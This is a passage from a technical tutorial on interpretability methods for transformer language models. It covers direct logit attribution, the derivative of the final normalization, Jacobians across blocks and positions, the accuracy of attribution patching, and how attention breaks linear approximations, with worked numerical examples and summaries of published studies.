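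Direct attribution keeps the later writes at their actual values, while the lens removes them. Without normalization, this difference doesn't change the effect computed for a perturbation, because the later writes cancel when we subtract one run from the other, but it does matter when we use the lens to read what a layer "predicts". If later layers add some vector b on every input, the lens always omits it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions* measured the resulting bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by averaging the lens's probabilities over many tokens and comparing them with the model's own average. At most layers, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The average outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

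Normalization also distorts what the lens shows, because the lens divides by the scale of the stream at layer l, which is usually smaller than the scale of the final stream. In GPT2-XL, the stream grows almost fivefold between blocks 5 and 41, so the same perturbation would look about five times as large through the lens at block 5 as at block 41, although its direct effect on the real logits is the same.

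### The derivative of the normalization

Let x be the stream just before the final normalization, with n coordinates. RMSNorm computes

norm(x) = γ ⊙ x / r, where r = √((x_1² + ⋯ + x_n²) / n)

Here γ is the learned gain, with one weight per coordinate, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. We omit the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If x_j changes slightly, two things happen. Coordinate j itself changes, and r changes at the rate x_j / (n r), which affects every coordinate. By the quotient rule, the derivative of x_i / r with respect to x_j is

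δ_ij / r - x_i x_j / (n r³)

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Since n r² = |x|², we can take out a factor of 1/r, and the whole matrix of derivatives is

J = diag(γ) (1/r) (I - x xᵀ / |x|²)

The matrix x xᵀ / |x|² picks out the part of a perturbation that lies along x, and subtracting it from I removes that part. A perturbation along x therefore has no effect, even if it is large, provided it doesn't reverse the stream's direction, because x and 2x have the same normalized version. *Simulated Adoption* (2026) uses this to argue that a model can't lose a right answer just because its final state gets shorter, and that the state's direction has to change.

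The normalization divides the rest of the perturbation by r, so the same perturbation has half the effect on a prompt where the final stream is twice as long. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) proves the formula and shows that the error of the linear prediction grows with the square of the perturbation's length relative to the length of x.

For a single logit, again with the gain merged into u_t, the formula becomes

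change in z_t ≈ u_t · d / r - z_t (x · d) / |x|²

The first term is the direct attribution of d, and the second comes from the change in scale. The ratio (x · d) / |x|² is the fraction by which d lengthens the stream, so a perturbation that lengthens the stream by 2% also shrinks every logit by 2%. If the logit difference between two tokens is 10, this reduces it by 0.2. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the second term is usually tiny because the direction is almost perpendicular to x. But many of a trained model's writes point partly along the stream or against it, so the second term can be larger for them.

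LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. If P is the matrix that does this and y = Px is the centred stream, the derivative is

J = diag(γ) (1/σ) (I - y yᵀ / |y|²) P

where σ is now the standard deviation of the coordinates. As *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes, this is the same structure acting on the centred state. Two directions now have no effect: the direction of the centred stream, and the direction (1, 1, …, 1), since adding the same number to every coordinate only changes the mean.

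#### A worked example

LayerNorm isn't useful in a stream with two coordinates, because it turns every vector into (-1, 1) or (1, -1), or into zero if the coordinates are equal. Dividing each vector by its length works, and differs from RMSNorm only by a constant factor.

Take x = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so its normalized version is (0.6, 0.8). Now add t(4, -3), which is perpendicular to x and, at t = 1, just as long. The linear prediction divides the perturbation by 5 and adds the result to (0.6, 0.8):

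| t | Linear prediction | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.68, 0.74) | (0.677, 0.736) |
| 1 | (1.4, 0.2) | (0.990, 0.141) |

The prediction is too large by a factor of √(1 + t²), which is an error of about 0.5% at t = 0.1 and 41% at t = 1. At t = 1 the stream is (7, 1), with length 7.07, but we are still dividing by 5. The prediction has exactly the right direction, so it shows A overtaking B, but it gives a logit difference of 1.2 when the true value is 0.85.

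### Freezing the scale

Researchers usually handle the final normalization by recording its divisor r in an ordinary run and treating it as a constant. For example, *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does this so that the contributions of components add up. The derivative of the normalization with respect to its input x is then I/r, without the term that removes the component along x. *Transforming Rank* (2026) makes the same change in a training experiment to separate the effect of rescaling from the effect of removing that component.

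The frozen scale and the full derivative give the same answer for a perturbation perpendicular to the stream, but completely different answers for one along it. If we add (3, 4) to the stream (3, 4), the true output stays at (0.6, 0.8), but freezing the scale gives (1.2, 1.6), which doubles both logits.

Freezing the scale is harmless for some purposes. All components that write to the same position are divided by the same number, so it can't change their ranking. For this reason, *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026), which ranks blocks by how much their removal would disturb the output, leaves out the scale. It also leaves out the removal of the component along the stream's direction, but only to save a run of the model. Since RMSNorm has no bias, a wrong scale multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which keeps the tokens in the right order but misstates the model's confidence.

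Some neurons work mainly by changing that confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which have large output weights but barely affect any logit directly. They found that GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions to almost zero, and that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those directions. This makes the stream's vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together.

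We can see this by giving the toy stream a third coordinate that W_U doesn't read. The stream (3, 4, 0) has length 5, and its normalized logits are 0.6 and 0.8. If a neuron writes (0, 0, 5), the length becomes 7.07 and the logits fall to 0.42 and 0.57. Direct attribution gives this neuron a score of zero. The full derivative at (3, 4, 0) also predicts no change, because the write is perpendicular to the stream and so changes its length only to second order.

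Stolfo and colleagues set single last-layer neurons to their average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it frozen, and compared the changes in the model's loss. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, there was no significant difference, so freezing the scale is safe for a typical last-layer neuron. For six entropy neurons, the difference was large, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained with the scale frozen. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in larger models, including LLaMA2 7B.

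### Models without LayerNorm

A more drastic solution is to remove the division from the model itself. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Changing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they changed one at a time and trained the model a little further after each step. They also added a training penalty that kept the scale of the final residual stream similar from token to token.

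The resulting models were slightly worse, with a loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model on text from the Pile, a large public collection, filtered to leave out tokens missing from their training data. The largest model failed very badly on a few sequences in the unfiltered collection. The models were also overconfident, and the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Medium no longer had any effect, as expected if they work through the LayerNorm scale.

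Baroni and colleagues then used these models to check direct logit attribution. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they calculated the attribution using the recorded scale and compared it with the direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's write from the final stream and normalizing again. (Stolfo and colleagues use "direct effect" for the effect with the scale frozen.) They measured both for the logit of the correct next token, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The attribution's average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect in the original model, 58% in a model with the same extra training but with LayerNorm left in, and 0% in the model without LayerNorm.

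The zero follows from the algebra, because the two calculations are the same without the division. The useful number is the 49%, which is surprisingly high for a method that people often describe as measuring the direct effect. It may overstate the problem for logit differences, because the error from a frozen scale is proportional to the logit. If all the logits have a large common part, most of the error cancels when we subtract one from another.

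Removing LayerNorm did not make total effects easier to predict. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the result of activation patching, on 480 prompts like "John gave a book to". They patched the residual stream before each block, where LayerNorm was supposed to be the main source of error. The estimates were no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm, so most of the error must come from attention and the MLPs.

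### Finding retrieval heads

Two studies from 2026 show how much the direct path can explain in larger models. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for the attention heads that find an answer in a long text when it must be inferred rather than copied. They tested on NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant sentence, the "needle", in a long context. In one of their illustrations, a head reads "Eiffel Tower" in the needle and writes in the direction of the answer, "Yuki".

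Their score is direct attribution applied to each position that a head reads from. They calculate the dot product of what the head writes from position j and the answer token's row of W_U. They then sum the scores over the needle's positions and subtract the average contribution of the same number of positions elsewhere. They replace the derivative of the final normalization with the identity matrix, so they ignore its scale and the direction it removes.

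To test the ranking, they disabled the top heads by replacing their queries with an average query, then measured the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on 800 new trials. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads reduced the score from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by an older method, based on which tokens a head attends to, reduced it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads left it close to the original level. Across six models from three families, disabling the 50 heads chosen by direct attribution brought the score close to zero in five and to 0.077 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

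Part of this success comes from comparing the needle with the rest of the text. When Gema and colleagues made the same comparison using only attention weights and ignoring the heads' outputs, they got 0.148 for Qwen3-8B. In Gemma-3-27B, this version did better than direct attribution, as disabling 20 heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for direct attribution. Disabling the heads with the most negative scores, whose contributions to the answer came mainly from outside the needle, did almost no harm, so a head can make a large direct contribution to the right logit without being important for the task.

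The best heads were mostly in late layers, which could be an artifact, since the direct path is less accurate for early ones. Gema and colleagues checked this in Gemma-3-27B with the tuned lens, which uses a matrix trained for each layer to approximate what the later layers do. The high scores stayed between layers 35 and 60, and only two new heads appeared, both in layer 11. The correction improved the choice of heads when they disabled many, but made the first few choices worse.

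They also compared the scores with activation patching, one head at a time, in two models. Patching includes a head's effects through all later layers, but takes roughly a hundred times as much compute. Both methods put most of the important heads in late layers, but their top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-12B, direct attribution also picked several heads in the first layer that patching didn't. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, or other heads may do the same job, so that patching one of them changes little. Gema and colleagues can't tell which. On this evidence, direct attribution identifies the layers with most of the important heads and a group of heads that matters as a whole, but it is a poor guide to the total effect of any one head.

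### Choosing what to delete from a cache

The second study, *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (Hwang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), used the direct path to save memory. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key-value cache gets very large on long texts. The goal was to delete the entries whose loss would change the model's predictions least, without rerunning the model for every possible deletion.

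They estimate the effect of a deletion in three steps:

1. In each layer, they remove the deleted entries from every head's weighted average and rescale the remaining attention weights so that they add up to 1. The change in the heads' writes is the perturbation at that layer.
2. They add up the perturbations from all layers, as if no later layer responded to any of them.
3. They multiply the sum by the derivative of the final normalization and by W_U, which gives the predicted change in the logits, and calculate the KL divergence between the old and the predicted probabilities.

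The derivative in step 3 is the one derived above, and applying it to a perturbation takes one dot product and no large matrix.

Hwang and colleagues checked the estimates in LLaMA3.1-8B by deleting many sets of entries and measuring the true KL divergence. The rank correlation between the estimates and the measured values was 0.77, where 1 means both put the deletions in the same order. It was 0.67 when they scored each entry separately and added the scores. The correlation was 0.53 for a method that measures the error in the attention output but doesn't follow it to the logits, and 0.45 for one based on attention weights.

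The better ranking also preserved more of the model's performance. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, LLaMA3.1-8B averaged 47.3 with the full cache. With 90% of the entries deleted, it scored 41.8 using this ranking and 37.8 using the best competing method. With half of them deleted, the scores were almost the same, at 47.0 and 46.9. When Hwang and colleagues left out the derivative of the final normalization, as Gema and colleagues do, performance fell.

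A rank correlation of 0.77 is good for a method that takes so little compute, but it only measures how well the method ranks the deletions. The estimated changes could all be half or twice their true size without affecting it. Because each deletion pattern perturbed many layers at once, the correlation also doesn't measure how well the direct path works for a perturbation at a single depth.

### At which depths the direct path works

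After the last block, no later block can change the perturbation's effect, so the direct effect is the total effect and only the final normalization can cause an error in the linear approximation. At earlier layers, the direct path is a good approximation only if the layer already writes in the directions that the unembedding reads. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that only the last layers have to do this. Earlier layers can store a concept along any direction that is useful for the next computation.

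Results with the logit lens fit this description. On one passage, *Eliciting Latent Predictions* found nothing interpretable in the lens's output for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also concludes that the lens's top predictions in early layers are hard to trust.

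*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied 16-layer OLMo models trained to have particular quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. At layer 7, the lens gave quirk-related tokens no more probability than the noise level in all but one case, and there the result was still about ten times weaker than at layers 14 and 15. Yet for the Italian food models, steering the text by adding a vector to the stream worked considerably better at the middle layer than at the later ones. A middle-layer perturbation can thus have a strong total effect even where the direct path shows almost nothing.

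The change from one regime to the other is gradual, and where it happens depends on the model. Layer-skipping experiments on Llama 3.1 70B place it around the middle, since later layers responded little to changes in the second half.

For a perturbation in the last few layers, the direct path with the derivative of the normalization gives a reasonable estimate of the change in the logits, unless the perturbation is large compared with the stream or acts mainly by changing the stream's length. In the rest of roughly the second half of the network, the estimate can still rank groups of components usefully, but the size of an individual effect needs checking with a real intervention. In the first half, even the sign of the predicted change may be wrong.

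## The Jacobian as the total first-order effect of a perturbation

The direct path leaves out everything that later layers do in response to a perturbation. If the perturbation is small enough, calculus can account for those responses too. Suppose we perturb the stream at position t after layer l and look at the final stream at position t′, which is either t itself or a later position. The Jacobian is the matrix

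J(t→t′) = ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)

The entry in row i and column j of J(t→t′) is the rate at which coordinate i of the final stream at t′ changes as coordinate j of the stream at t increases. If we add the vector a d to the stream at t, the final stream at t′ changes by approximately a J(t→t′) d, and the relative error goes to zero as a does (unless the first-order change is zero).

To get from there to the logits, we multiply by J_norm, the derivative of the final normalization at t′, and by the unembedding:

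change in the logits at t′ ≈ a W_U J_norm J(t→t′) d

Replacing J(t→t) with the identity matrix I gives the direct effect from the previous section, so J(t→t) − I is the contribution of the later layers at that position.

### One factor for each block

Let d_k be the small change in the stream at position t as it enters block k, and let A_k be the matrix of derivatives of the block's output f_k with respect to its input at that position. Since h_(k+1) = h_k + f_k(h_k), the change after the block is

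d_(k+1) = d_k + A_k d_k = (I + A_k) d_k

Each later block multiplies the change by another such factor, so

J(t→t) = (I + A_(L-1)) ⋯ (I + A_(l+1))(I + A_l)

A transformer made only of linear blocks would give a product of the same form. The difference is that A_k now depends on the stream, so every prompt and position has its own matrices. Multiplying out the brackets gives

J(t→t) = I + Σ_k A_k + Σ_(j>k) A_j A_k + ⋯

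with one term for every choice of which blocks to go through and which to skip. With 16 blocks remaining, there are 2^16 = 65,536 terms. The term I is the path that skips them all, which is the direct effect. In the term A_k, block k responds to the perturbation and the skip connections carry its response to the end. In A_j A_k, block j responds to what block k wrote in response. The total first-order effect on the final stream is J d, the direct effect is d, and the indirect effect is (J - I) d.

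In the toy example, we added (2, 0) to the stream (3, 4) at a middle layer. Suppose two blocks remain, each with one ReLU neuron. The first neuron takes the first coordinate minus half the second as its input, and adds its activation to the second coordinate. The second neuron reads the second coordinate and adds half its activation to the first. The perturbation then has four paths to the end:

| Path | Change in the final stream | Change in A minus B |
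|---|---|---|
| Skips both blocks | (2, 0) | +2 |
| First block only | (0, 2) | -2 |
| Second block only | (0, 0) | 0 |
| First block, then second | (1, 0) | +1 |
| Total | (3, 2) | +1 |

The unperturbed stream ends at (5.5, 5) and the perturbed one at (8.5, 7). The true change is +1, but the direct path predicts +2. The Jacobian is exact here because both neurons stay active.

### Weak responses add up

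Now suppose the stream has a single coordinate and 20 blocks remain. If each block responds to a change by adding 10% of it, the total effect is 1.1^20 = 6.73 times the perturbation. If each block subtracts 10%, it is 0.9^20 = 0.12 times. The direct effect is 1 in both cases. We can group the paths by the number of blocks they go through:

| Blocks on the path | Number of paths | Sum if blocks add 10% | Sum if blocks subtract 10% |
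|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.00 | -2.00 |
| 2 | 190 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1.14 | -1.14 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5 or more | 1,042,380 | 0.20 | -0.12 |
| Total | 1,048,576 | 6.73 | 0.12 |

A path through two blocks has a weight of only 0.01, but there are 190 such paths, so their combined weight is 1.9, compared with 1 for the direct path. Adding the separate responses of the 20 blocks to the direct effect therefore isn't enough. When the blocks subtract, the sum is 1 - 2 = -1, which has the wrong sign.

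*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) makes the same point for the full matrices. The product for a pre-norm model always contains the identity term I, but the other terms can cancel it, so a perturbation isn't guaranteed to get through.

The one-dimensional case is extreme because every response lies along the perturbation. Even there, if ten blocks add 10% and ten subtract 10%, the total is about 0.90 times the direct effect. With thousands of coordinates, a block can also respond in a direction perpendicular to the change it receives. If all 20 blocks do this, each with a response 10% as long as the change it receives, the change ends up only about 10% longer than it started. The gap between the total and direct effects therefore depends on both the size of the responses and whether they line up.

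*Transforming Rank* groups the paths in the same way for networks of 48 feedforward blocks with random weights and no attention. In these networks, paths through few blocks account for most of the Jacobian's size. Scaling down the blocks' outputs increases the short paths' share, since the contribution of a path through k blocks is multiplied by the scale factor k times. Training could change this share, because it can align the blocks' responses.

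### Paths between positions

The product formula for J(t→t) is exact even in a model with attention, because a change that spreads from position t to later positions can never go on to affect t. But the matrix A_k must include how the heads at t respond to a change at t.

For a later position t′, every path has to go through at least one attention head. Write A_k(t→t′) for the derivative of what block k writes at t′ with respect to the stream at t. A path that crosses over in block k contributes

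(factors at t′ for the blocks after k) · A_k(t→t′) · (factors at t for the blocks before k)

The Jacobian J(t→t′) is the sum of these products over k, plus the paths that pass through one or more positions in between. It has no identity term I, so the direct effect on a later position is zero. If we perturb the stream at "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt, any effect on the prediction after "in" is indirect.

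Emadi splits the derivative of an attention layer into a value pathway and an attention-weight pathway, both of which the Jacobian includes. In the value pathway, the attention pattern stays fixed and the heads carry a transformed copy of the perturbation. The attention-weight pathway covers the resulting change in the pattern, which alters how much a head takes from each position.

### Computing the effect without the matrix

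A Jacobian between two positions in a stream with 4,096 coordinates has almost 17 million entries, but we rarely need them all. To find the effects of a single perturbation d, we can use forward differentiation, which starts from d and applies d_(k+1) = d_k + A_k d_k block by block, along with the terms that carry the change to other positions. Software can compute each product A_k d_k from the block's operations without building A_k. One pass gives the first-order effect on every logit at every later position.

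Backward differentiation suits the opposite case, with one output and many possible perturbations. For the logit difference between A and B, it starts at the final stream with

g_L = J_normᵀ (u_A - u_B)

where u_A and u_B are the tokens' rows in W_U, and goes back through the blocks. At a single position the step is

g_k = g_(k+1) + A_kᵀ g_(k+1)

The vector g_l is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to h_l. To first order, adding a perturbation a d to h_l is predicted to change the logit difference by a (g_l · d). One backward pass computes this gradient at every layer and position. In a full model, each step of that pass also adds the gradient that flows back from later positions through attention.

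In the two-block example, the gradient starts as (1, -1) and becomes (1, -0.5) before the second block and (0.5, -0.25) before the first. The dot product of this last gradient with the perturbation (2, 0) is 1, as in the table. The same gradient gives the prediction for any other small perturbation at that layer, without going through the paths again.

The full matrix requires much more computation because it takes one backward pass for each coordinate of the final stream. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, computed 768 complete Jacobians for each of four models, the largest of which, Qwen3-14B, has a stream with 5,120 coordinates. To find the effects of particular directions on each of the next 128 positions, they instead computed the products of the Jacobian with those directions.

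### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation it replaces. Attribution patching estimates the results of all these runs from one gradient.

Let m be the measure of interest, such as a logit difference. Let v be an activation in the original run, and v′ its value in the other run. Activation patching measures m(v′) - m(v), with everything after the patched activation recomputed. To first order, this is

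m(v′) - m(v) ≈ (v′ - v) · ∂m/∂v

The activation v can be a stream vector, a head's output or a single neuron. If a layer adds v to the stream, the gradient with respect to v is the backward vector g at the point where v joins the stream. Using g_L instead would limit the estimate to the direct effect.

Attribution patching takes two runs of the model, one for each set of activations, and one backward pass. Nanda, who developed the method at Anthropic, compares it with activation patching in *Attribution Patching*, using the example of patching every attention head at every position in GPT-2 XL. With a 100-token prompt, activation patching needs 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four runs, which makes it 30,000 times faster. In a larger example from *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters,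 has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch.

Because the estimate is linear, the estimates for an MLP's neurons sum to the estimate for the whole MLP. Nanda notes that estimates can also be added for heads in the same layer, but not for heads in different layers. A later head's output depends on the earlier head's output, so adding their estimates counts some of the effect twice.

Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates, then checking them with real patching. In Nanda's experience, the estimates are decent for small changes, such as patching a single head's output, but bad for replacing an entire residual stream vector.

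### How accurate the estimates are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching estimates with real patching for 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. On sentences like "John gave a book to", where the names were swapped between the two runs, the error was 15% to 22% in all five models. On factual questions it was 42% to 69%, though one word was replaced with a random token in the other run, which is a less natural change.

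The error figures for factual questions may overstate how badly the linear approximation fails. Zhang and Wang also tried two methods that follow the change from v to v′ in small steps, and both should approach the true effect as the steps get smaller. On factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, attribution patching had an error of 51.7%, and the two stepwise methods had errors of 40.7% and 40.6%. Their close agreement suggests that much of the error comes from something in the comparison other than the linear approximation. On the swapped names in Llama-3.1-8B, however, one of these methods reduced the error from 19.8% to 3.5%, so the linear approximation caused most of the error there.

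According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component. When they tried to correct the estimates for neurons using only the curvature of each neuron's own activation function, the error rose above 750%. This fits the earlier result for GPT-2, where the estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm.

Linear estimates usually rank components more accurately than they measure individual effects. For the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads that real patching ranked highest. But it underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th instead of 7th.

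Some of these misses occur when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is -0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient gives -0.99 for the indirect effect, that estimate is off by only 10%, but the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues found two badly underestimated MLP components whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. Among components with a direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77. To address this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so that the same cancellation doesn't shrink every estimate. This requires an extra backward pass per layer. They treat saturated attention, where the gradient is close to zero although a larger change would matter, as a separate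 problem.

#### Errors that don't average out

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors often don't cancel over many components or prompts. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and their errors were similar from one set of prompts to another. On a single prompt, the errors of many components also tended to have the same sign.

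This makes some of the error correctable. Zhang and colleagues patched 256 neurons per layer in Gemma-2-9B to measure their actual effects. They chose some of these neurons as a representative sample and shifted the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by the sample's median error. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error in two Qwen models. But on the name task, the same procedure increased the error in one of those models by 52%, so a correction needs to be tested on the task it will be used for.

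The estimates can also fail almost completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions, and found a correlation of 0.089, which is not significantly different from zero. Attribution patching predicted that changes to words about direction would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative.

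### What trained Jacobians look like

A Jacobian may amplify some directions strongly and pass on others weakly. Its singular values measure this: each is the factor by which the matrix stretches one of a set of perpendicular input directions. To summarize them, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, use the effective rank,

exp(-Σ_i p_i log p_i), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

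and σ_i are the singular values. If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n.

In Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096 coordinates, the effective rank was about 436 for the last block alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 blocks. For the product of Gemma 4 E4B's 42 blocks, it was 5.9. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the full product fell from about 326 before training to about 42 at the end of pretraining. This drop is about eightfold, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude. The untrained network's last block alone had an effective rank of about 4,006, so multiplying the blocks together reduced it about twelvefold even before training.

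Fernando and Guitchounts overstate their result when they conclude that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive in Llama, because a low effective rank does not mean that the other directions are lost. Effective rank squares the singular values, so it gives most weight to the directions that the matrix stretches most. A matrix that stretches one direction a hundredfold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of about 20, although it preserves all 4,096 directions. A low effective rank does mean that a few directions can have far larger effects than the rest, so two perturbations of equal length may have very different effects on the output.

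The way they computed the matrices is a more serious limitation. They took the stream at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and ran each block on that one vector, without the rest of the text. This removes attention between positions, and every head gives the only position a weight of 1, whatever the query and key. On real text, a head may put most of its weight on other positions and pass on much less of a change at its own. The products describe the blocks acting on isolated tokens, and the Jacobian of the whole model on a passage could look different.

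Measurements of single blocks have the same limitation, but they show how the balance between the skip connection and the block's response changes with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts divided the size of A_k by the size of I + A_k, where a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In Llama, this ratio fell from 0.963 to 0.518 over the depth of the model. If the diagonal entries of A_k average about zero, a ratio of 0.963 means the response is about 3.6 times as large as the identity, and 0.518 means it is about 0.6 times as large. Relative to the skip connection, late blocks therefore respond much less than early ones, but their responses are still not small.

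The Jacobians that Ostrow and colleagues computed do include attention. They map perturbations at each position in the middle block to their effects at the next position in the last block, for 96 prompts including news, recipes and Python code. The singular values roughly follow a power law, so here too some directions have much larger effects than others, but there is no sharp cutoff after the first few. Because these Jacobians connect different positions, they contain no identity term, and every effect they capture passes through attention. We can't use them to determine how much the missing context affected the effective ranks measured for single tokens.

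### Which positions a perturbation reaches

A perturbation at one position can affect all later ones, but the effects are very uneven. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured this in Qwen3-8B with what they call Jacobian energy,

E_l(t, t′) = ‖∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)‖²

This is one number for each pair of positions, and it combines the effects of perturbations in all directions. They found that a small share of the pairs holds most of the energy at a given layer, and that the concentration increases with depth. Total energy decreases with depth, as expected when fewer blocks remain to amplify a change.

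To see where the energy is, Yan and colleagues plotted the 400 strongest pairs in each layer, about 13% of the total. Many of them connect a position to itself or to one close by, particularly in later layers. The identity term helps explain this because it contributes only when t′ = t, and few attention layers remain near the end of the network to carry a change to other positions. Skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B likewise had little effect on later positions.

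Most of the other strong pairs involve a few special positions that affect many later positions or are affected by many earlier ones. For a perturbation at an ordinary position late in the network, it may be enough to calculate the effect on the next token. A perturbation at a position that many others attend to can change predictions throughout the rest of the text.

However, a pair's energy doesn't determine what a particular perturbation will do. The energy can be high because the Jacobian strongly amplifies a few directions, and a perturbation perpendicular to those may hardly reach the other position. To find a perturbation's first-order effect, we multiply the Jacobian by it, which takes a single forward-mode differentiation pass.

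## How attention layers break the linear approximation

A large perturbation can change which positions a head attends to, and the Jacobian at the starting point often gives no warning of this.

An attention head moves information between positions linearly as long as its attention pattern stays fixed. The nonlinearity comes from the pattern, which depends on the queries and keys through a softmax.

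### The value term and the pattern term

Consider one head at one position. Let v_j = W_O W_V x_j be the vector the head would write if it gave position j a weight of 1. If s_j is the score of position j and p_j is its weight, the head writes

o = Σ_j p_j v_j

Suppose a perturbation changes each v_j by a small amount dv_j and each weight by dp_j. By the product rule, the head's output changes by

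do = Σ_j p_j dv_j + Σ_j dp_j v_j

The first sum is the value term (Emadi's value pathway), and the second is the pattern term (the attention-weight pathway). If the scores change by ds_j, the derivative of the softmax gives dp_j = p_j (ds_j - Σ_k p_k ds_k), which turns the pattern term into

Σ_j p_j ds_j (v_j - o)

The pattern term is a combination of the vectors v_j - o, which don't depend on the perturbation. The perturbation determines only how much of each one the head adds. The term is small if all the scores change by the same amount, or if the positions whose scores change have almost no attention weight or have vectors v_j close to the head's original output o.

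The score changes come from the query q and the keys k_j. With n coordinates in a key,

ds_j = (dq · k_j + q · dk_j) / √n

A perturbation at an earlier position changes only that position's key and value, while one at the position whose output the head is computing also changes the query, and therefore the attention scores of all positions.

### Perturbations that don't add up

For changes of finite size, which we write with Δ, there is a third sum:

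o′ - o = Σ_j p_j Δv_j + Σ_j Δp_j v_j + Σ_j Δp_j Δv_j

An attention head multiplies values by attention weights, so the change in its output can include products of weight changes and value changes. The effects of two perturbations therefore may not add. Suppose a head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each, and each position's value would contribute 3 to the logit difference if its weight were 1. One perturbation raises the first position's 3 to 5, which changes the total by +1. Another raises the first position's weight to 0.9 and lowers the second's to 0.1, which doesn't change the total because the two values contribute equally. Together they give 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8, a change of +1.8.

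The scores, being products themselves, add another such term:

(q + Δq) · (k + Δk) = q · k + Δq · k + q · Δk + Δq · Δk

If one perturbation of scale a changes both the query and the key, the product of the two changes grows with a². *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query 4X and a key 5X. At X = 3 the score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting X to zero lowers the score by 180, but the derivative predicts a drop of 360, because it adds the 180 lost by removing the query to the 180 lost by removing the key. The paper halves the gradient, which gives the exact change when X is set to zero but not in general. If X rises from 3 to 6, the score rises by 540, while the derivative predicts 360 and half the derivative predicts 180.

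### Saturated attention

The softmax causes larger errors. With only two positions, the first position's weight depends only on s, the gap between its score and the other's:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-s)) = sigmoid(s)

The slope of this function is p(1 - p). At s = 10 the weight is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.000045. At s = 0 the weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25, its maximum.

| Starting gap | Change in gap | Predicted change in weight | True change in weight |
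|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | -1 | -0.000045 | -0.000078 |
| 10 | -10 | -0.00045 | -0.5 |
| 0 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.23 |
| 0 | +10 | +2.5 | +0.5 |

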